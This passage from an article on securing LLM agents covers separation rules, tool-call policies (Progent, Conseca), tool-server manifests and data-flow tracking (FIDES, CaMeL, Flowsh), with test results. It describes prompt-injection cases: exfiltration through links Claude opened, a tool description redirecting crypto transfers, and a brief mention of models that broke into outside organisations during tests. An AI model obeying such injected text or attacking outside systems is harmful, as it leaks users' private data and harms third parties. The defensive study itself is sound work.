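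The bug-fixing agent has all three properties, since it reads strangers' reports, holds private code and credentials, and submits changes. The operator could extend the sub-agent arrangement described earlier by having one agent read the report and the error log. A second agent would hold the code and credentials and see only the first agent's description of the bug.

If that description is free text, it can carry an injection, and the two agents together have all three properties even though neither does alone. The shared ticket store has the same problem. An operator therefore has to apply the Rule of Two to every group of agents that can pass text to one another. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) makes the related point that a message from one agent should not become an unchecked command to another. Instead of writing free text, the first agent could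 fill in a form with the name of the faulty function, the input that causes the crash and the type of error. That would be enough to describe a crash that happens on certain dates, but probably not a complaint that a page is confusing.

Meta also allows an agent to change properties during a session. It could start by browsing the web without access to private data, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files. The switch has to be permanent for that session, because any hostile content from the web stays in the model's input.

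### What separation costs and what it misses

The main objection is that the forbidden combination is often what makes an agent useful. An email assistant can't do its job well if it can't read strangers' messages, see the inbox or send replies. Meta admits that some uses in high demand won't fit the rule, such as background work where stopping for approval would defeat the purpose. Its usual answer is human approval, but that looks weak given Anthropic's experiment, in which only 13.6% of testers refused a dangerous command.

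Willison argues in his running collection of notes, *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, that blocking the ways to send data out usually reduces usefulness the least. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which began reaching ordinary accounts in June 2026, takes this approach by limiting outgoing requests, though injections can still make ChatGPT's answers wrong. OpenAI's security chief described it as a setting for people at higher risk and said it sacrifices some function, so most users will presumably keep all three properties.

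Preventing an agent from sending data out is also hard. Claude's chat service could open only web addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that appeared on pages it had already opened. In July 2026, Willison reported that a researcher had used the last of these permissions to make Claude reveal a user's name, city and employer through the links it opened. Anthropic removed that permission.

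Even an agent that obeys the rule can do harm. The models that broke into outside organisations during tests had only internet access and a task, with no private data to protect. An agent that reads nothing from strangers is still vulnerable to its own user, as the February exercise showed. Meta says the rule supplements least privilege and doesn't replace it.

A newer objection is that models now resist injection so well that separation isn't worth the effort. Anthropic commissioned a test of 72 injection scenarios, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. If the attempts were independent, that result would still be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%, and repeating 72 scenarios reveals less than trying 720 different attacks would. Willison wanted more independent confirmation. He doubted that any version of auto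 mode could catch, for example, a project whose ordinary-looking test instructions install a malicious package. He looked instead for a practical way to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

The test results may justify skipping the split for a coding agent that works on public code and has no valuable credentials. But if the agent can reach customer records or the build server, even a 0.4% attack success rate would be too high, because an attacker can send hundreds of bug reports.

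## Rules on tool calls and data, for what the network cannot see

An office agent that emails a contract to a colleague connects to the company's mail service. If a prompt injection makes the agent email the contract to a stranger, the agent opens the same connection with the same credential, so a hostname rule has to allow both messages or block both. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), a paper on deploying one of the defences described below, points out that an injection can still send private data in a plausible email if a sandbox permits outgoing mail. The messages differ in their recipient, which the agent states in its tool call before anything reaches the network.

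Hosted connectors, tool servers that a provider runs on its own machines, hide even more. When an agent asks a hosted mail connector to send a message, the operator's proxy handles at most the request to the connector. The connector then contacts the mail service from the provider's network, where the operator's allowlist doesn't apply. The operator also can't assume that the provider controls access well. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) cites a measurement of 7,973 remote tool servers, about 41% of which offered tools without authentication.

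Wei and Xiong also describe how a restriction can get lost between systems. Suppose a user wants an agent to send one summary to Alice. The agent receives a credential for sending mail, and the mail service checks only that the credential is valid, so every check succeeds without confirming that the recipient is Alice. Wei and Xiong propose defining an agent's permissions by effects, such as what it may disclose and to whom, or how much it may spend. Their model is theoretical, but other researchers have built and tested similar systems.

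Fixed-function devices have a milder version of this problem. A home router can't tell an "unlock" command from a battery check if both travel over a smart lock's encrypted connection to its maker. But the lock accepts only a few commands, and its maker can build checks for each. An agent may have dozens of tools from different suppliers, and its operator has to decide what each one may do.

### An allowlist of tool calls

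*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) places a checkpoint between an agent and its tools, which checks each call against a set of rules without using a language model. Each rule allows or forbids a tool when the call's arguments meet certain conditions, such as matching an exact value, a list of values or a text pattern. The checkpoint goes through the "forbid" rules for that tool first, then the "allow" rules, and applies the first one whose conditions hold. If none applies, it blocks the call and returns the reason, so that the agent can try something else.

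Here is a policy in simplified Progent style for the bug-fixing agent, which is working on report 412 in a project called "calendar".

```
allow   read_report    when project = "calendar" and number = 412
allow   read_file      when project = "calendar"
allow   submit_change  when project = "calendar" and branch = "fix-412"
forbid  submit_change  when files match "build-settings/"
```

The agent might finish its fix and submit it. Or a prompt injection in the report might make it try to change the build settings or copy a password file to a stranger's project.

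| Call to submit_change | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Project "calendar", branch "fix-412", file "dates.py" | Allowed | The "allow" rule matches |
| Project "calendar", branch "fix-412", file "build-settings/deploy" | Refused | The "forbid" rule comes first |
| Project "stranger/notes", branch "main", file "passwords.txt" | Refused | No rule matches |

All three calls would go to the same code host. Anthropic's Git proxy similarly checks branches, but it has to parse Git traffic, while a tool-call rule checks the arguments before the request is sent.

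The example omits a tool that most coding agents need, one that runs any command. Its only argument is a line of text, and a harmless-looking command to run the project's tests could start a script that does almost anything. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody can reliably predict what such commands will do, so a system has to monitor them as they run. Rules on arguments work best when each tool does one well-defined thing.

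### Policies written by a model

Writing a new policy by hand for every bug report would take too much work. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a system in which a language model writes the policy from the user's request and information the developer trusts, such as file names and known email addresses. Like ClawGuard, described earlier, Conseca keeps the contents of incoming messages away from the policy writer.

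Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca on 20 office tasks with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model now several generations old. The agent completed an average of 12 tasks with Conseca, 14 with no policy, and none with a fixed policy that blocked every change. They also planted an email asking the agent to forward all messages about urgent security flaws to an employee. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort the mail. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, where the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails.

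That exception illustrates a limit the researchers acknowledge: a policy writer that can't read an email can't determine which actions to allow when the work depends on what the email asks for.

A model can also write a flawed rule and give it a reasonable explanation. In the sample policy that Tsai and Bagdasarian published, recipients must be on the company's email list according to the explanation, but the rule only checks that the address contains "@work.com". An outsider with a longer domain that starts with "work.com" could pass the check, and a reviewer who read only the explanation would miss this. The rule also requires the word "urgent" in the subject line, which would block many legitimate replies.

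Progent lets a model revise the policy as the agent learns more. In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The list requires reading recent messages and posting a summary to Slack, so the model proposes adding those tools. Once the agent knows the user's Slack name, the model proposes allowing posts only to that recipient.

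The danger is that an injection could persuade the model to propose a harmful permission. A solver, a program that tests logical conditions, therefore compares the old and new policies. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, the new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

meaning that it allows nothing the old policy refused. Any other change needs approval, including one that swaps one permitted recipient for another. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile tool results may cause Progent's updates to loosen its limits. The solver prevents this from happening silently, but it can't help if the approver accepts every request.

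Shi and colleagues tested that worst case by approving every request automatically. Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and Slack tasks, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second benchmark, ASB. Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. The researchers report that agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before.

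Most of the reduction came from the first policy, which cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5% with updates turned off. With updates on and a careful person reviewing the policies, the rate was zero, and only 6% of updates needed approval. The researchers also tried three attacks designed to defeat Progent, including text addressed to the model that updates the policy, and the success rate rose only slightly.

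The main tests used GPT-4o, against which injections succeed far more often than against current models. With Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model from 2025, attacks succeeded 6.8% of the time without Progent and 0.5% with it. The absolute reduction in attacks would probably be even smaller with a 2026 model, but the rules would still block forbidden calls, whatever led the model to request them.

### Manifests for tool servers

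The closest equivalent to a MUD file is a permission manifest for a tool server. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) presents a system built around such manifests. Each one lists the kinds of access a server needs, such as reading files or making outgoing connections. When the server starts, the user approves the particular folders and addresses, and a container blocks everything else.

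Bühler and colleagues tested AgentBound with malicious servers. One supposedly provided Google Maps but sent its requests to another address, and the container blocked them. Another only told the time, but its description contained instructions for the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers that the agent made with a different tool. AgentBound couldn't stop that, because the transfer still went through a permitted service. A rule restricting the transfer's recipient could have stopped it.

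The researchers had language models write manifests from the source code of 296 popular servers. They report 80.9% accuracy, but this is based on only 17 approvals and 4 rejections from the servers' developers, because most of the 96 projects they contacted never replied. In a separate check on 48 servers, 28 of the generated manifests exactly matched ones written by hand. Most of the errors were missing permissions, which would make a server fail rather than give it too much access.

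Writing those 48 manifests by hand took 16 hours, or 20 minutes each. That is far quicker than recording a device's traffic for months, partly because the manifests contain less detail. About 83% of the 296 servers needed outgoing connections, and a manifest can leave the user to supply the addresses. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) sketches, but does not test, a more detailed manifest with permitted arguments, an expiry time and the publisher's signature. An operator also can't put a hosted connector in a container, so the connector's manifest would only be a promise from the provider.

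### Tracking where data came from

Even a rule that fixes an email's recipient can't distinguish a harmless summary from a password in the message. Data-flow tracking handles this by labelling data according to its source and keeping the labels attached as the agent uses the data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents a system of this kind called FIDES.

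One label records whether the data is trusted, and another records who may read it. When an agent combines data, the result is untrusted if any part is untrusted. Only people who may read every part may read the result. For example, if Ana, Ben and Chloe may read one document and Ben, Chloe and Dev may read another, only Ben and Chloe may read a summary of both.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, use a simple rule for calls that send data out. The call may proceed if

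the agent has read only trusted data, or every recipient may read what it sends.

Suppose Ana and Ben are allowed to read a contract, and the agent has just read a stranger's email. The agent can still send the contract to Ben, but not to the stranger. If Ana asks for the contract to be sent to an outside lawyer before the agent has read anything untrusted, the first half of the rule allows it, because no outsider could have influenced the decision.

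Reading one untrusted email would restrict everything the agent does afterwards, so FIDES stores untrusted text in a variable and shows the main model only the variable's name. The main model can pass the text, without reading it, to a tool or to a second model that has no tools and must answer in a fixed form. If the answer to "does this email request a meeting?" can only be yes or no, an attacker has at most one bit of influence over the main model.

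CaMeL, another design from 2025, is stricter. Its main model writes a plan in a limited form of Python, and software checks the origin of the data at each tool call. According to Kolluri and colleagues, the plan can't depend on what the tools return. FIDES can reveal a variable to the main model, but the rest of the task then runs under tighter restrictions. *Operationalizing CaMeL* criticises the choice of Python because some of the language's features make it hard to prove in advance where information will go.

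FIDES guarantees that private data can't flow directly to anyone who isn't allowed to read it, provided the labels and rules are right. The guarantee doesn't cover what an observer can infer from which requests the agent makes and when (the narrow channels described earlier). An attacker can also corrupt the text itself, for instance by making the second model return an empty summary.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent without rules, and none succeeded with the rules in force. However, the researchers had labelled as untrusted every data field that the attacks used. The result therefore shows that the enforcement works, but not that an operator would label every dangerous source correctly.

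The rules prevented many legitimate tasks as well. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no rules | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with data-flow rules | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with data-flow rules | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Hiding untrusted text recovered much of the loss in every group of tasks except travel, where GPT-4o had trouble using the variables. With o1, a stronger model at the time, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Better models won't remove all the failures, because many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the rules are meant to prevent.

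Kolluri and colleagues reduced the interruptions by telling the model about the labels and rules so that it could plan around them. Their agent, Prudentia, can also ask a person to vouch for a piece of data instead of approving each action that depends on it. For an email with ten tasks, the person answers one question instead of ten. Prudentia needed up to 1.9 times fewer human decisions than FIDES on AgentDojo. But if the person vouches for an email that contains an injection, that one mistake allows every action that follows.

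### Losing network access during a task

Kim and colleagues extended data-flow tracking to commands in November 2026. Their system, Flowsh, runs each command in a sandbox, records which files it opens and sends its traffic through a decrypting proxy. It holds the command's file changes in a temporary layer and checks them before they become permanent. Network requests can't be undone, so the proxy checks each one before sending it.

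The result is an allowlist that changes with what the agent has read. For example, if the operator labels the company's code as trusted and private, and outside websites as untrusted and public, the bug-fixing agent's access narrows as it works.

| What the agent has read | Combined label | Where it may connect |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Trusted, public | Anywhere |
| The request and an outside error log | Untrusted, public | Anywhere |
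| The request, the log and private code | Untrusted, private | Only destinations allowed to read the code |

After the last step, the agent can't download a date library without approval, because the download request could carry private code in its URL. It is better to fetch the library before opening the code.

In testing Flowsh, the researchers assumed that the attacker chose everything the model produced once hostile text reached it, so the model's own resistance to injection made no difference. They used GPT-6.2 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, on 17 office and software tasks and 19 attacks, and ran each three times. They compared Flowsh with a sandbox that allowed everything, a standard one based on Claude Code's settings, and a strict one that blocked file changes and all connections except those to package registries.

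| Defence | Tasks completed, with approvals | Approvals per completed task | Tasks completed, no approvals | Attacks that succeeded, no approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything allowed | 96.1% | 6.7 | 94.1% | 100% |
| Standard sandbox | 76.5% | 5.7 | 76.5% | 7.7% |
| Strict sandbox | 47.1% | 0 | 47.1% | 0% |
| Flowsh | 88.2% | 1.2 | 58.8% | 0% |

With someone available to approve exceptions, Flowsh completed more tasks than the standard sandbox and prompted the user far less often. With no one to approve them, it was safer but completed fewer tasks. The standard sandbox failed only three times against these attacks, each time to the same attack, which wrote to a settings file. No data left through a permitted site, though a tester who had looked for a route like the one in the Cowork case might have found one.

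The approval figures depend on two assumptions. The researchers counted an approval for every action a defence couldn't guarantee was safe, which isn't how existing products decide when to ask. They also simulated an approver who always recognised an attack, whereas most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment let a dangerous command through. Flowsh may make attacks easier to recognise, since the first question was about the attack itself in 39 of 45 attack runs. Kim and colleagues haven't yet tested whether this helps real people decide correctly.

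Without approvals, Flowsh completed only 6 of 27 runs of tasks that combine untrusted and private data, but all 24 runs of the other tasks. The bug-fixing agent's work combines both kinds of data. Flowsh did better on Terminal-Bench, the command-line benchmark, where it needed only 0.4 approvals per completed task, but the researchers had labelled the task files there as public.

Flowsh also labels data by site, so a colleague's code and a stranger's bug report get the same label if both come directly from GitHub. It treats opening a file as reading all of it, which can restrict the agent unnecessarily. Tasks took 17% to 34% longer with Flowsh than in the sandbox that allowed everything.

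### The cost of maintaining the rules

A hostname rule has the same form for every website, but each tool needs its own rules. Tsai and Bagdasarian needed less than a day to add an email tool and part of a file tool to Conseca. Keeping the rules up to date may take more work, because a tool can change what it does while keeping the same name and arguments. Wei and Xiong recommend rechecking a tool's effects whenever its version changes. Data-flow tracking also requires someone to label every mailbox, folder and website, and to update the labels when people join or leave a project.

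Rules that examine one call at a time can also miss harm that adds up across calls. Wei and Xiong give the example of two agents that each have permission to make one purchase and together buy two. A limit for the whole task needs a shared record that every agent updates before it acts.

Even when well maintained, these rules cannot ensure that permitted work is good. The example policy allows the coding agent to submit a change to "dates.py", whether the change fixes the bug or adds a hidden flaw. A data-flow rule could require approval because the agent had read a stranger's report, but it would then require approval for every legitimate fix too.

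### Where network rules work better

Tool-call rules apply only to actions that go through the tools. If the coding agent downloads a malicious package and runs the project's tests, code in the package can open its own connection without a tool call. If the sandbox's only route out is the proxy, the network rules still apply to that connection. When Progent runs as a separate proxy, it also can't check tools built into the agent product.

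Network rules are also easier to keep out of the agent's reach. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examined OpenClaw and three similar agents. All four enforced their file restrictions at the same privilege level as the code that processed incoming text, so an attacker who took over that code could bypass the restrictions. A proxy outside the sandbox doesn't have this weakness. Tool-call checks can also run in a separate, protected process, but someone has to build them that way.

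Progent, Conseca and FIDES all treat the user's request as trustworthy, so they might not have stopped the February exercise, in which an employee pasted in a hostile prompt. A policy based on that prompt could allow the agent to send out the credentials, and so could the data-flow rule, because the agent had read nothing labelled untrusted. An allowlist would still have blocked the transfer to an unlisted address. Operators of Flowsh can remove the exception for trusted requests, but Kim and colleagues expect this to require more approvals.

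Data-flow rules about secrecy don't protect outsiders either. In the second row of the Flowsh example, the agent has read untrusted text but holds nothing private, so it is allowed to connect anywhere. Malicious instructions in an error log could lead it to attack someone else's website. An allowlist would prevent that unless the target was on the list.

The value of the extra rules depends on the agent. For an agent that processes invoices, a short network allowlist and a rule limiting payments to known vendors would cover most of the risk. A coding agent benefits most from rules on what it may write to the code host, since it can't work without that connection. For an agent that uses hosted connectors, tool-call rules may be the only way the operator can restrict what the connectors do.

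Research agents have the most to gain from access that narrows once they open private files, because nobody can list in advance the sites they will need. They can browse freely until they open those files, then lose access to the open web. In the Flowsh tests, the standard sandbox failed mainly because its allowlist blocked sites that the tasks required. Flowsh could allow many of those connections because they carried no private data.
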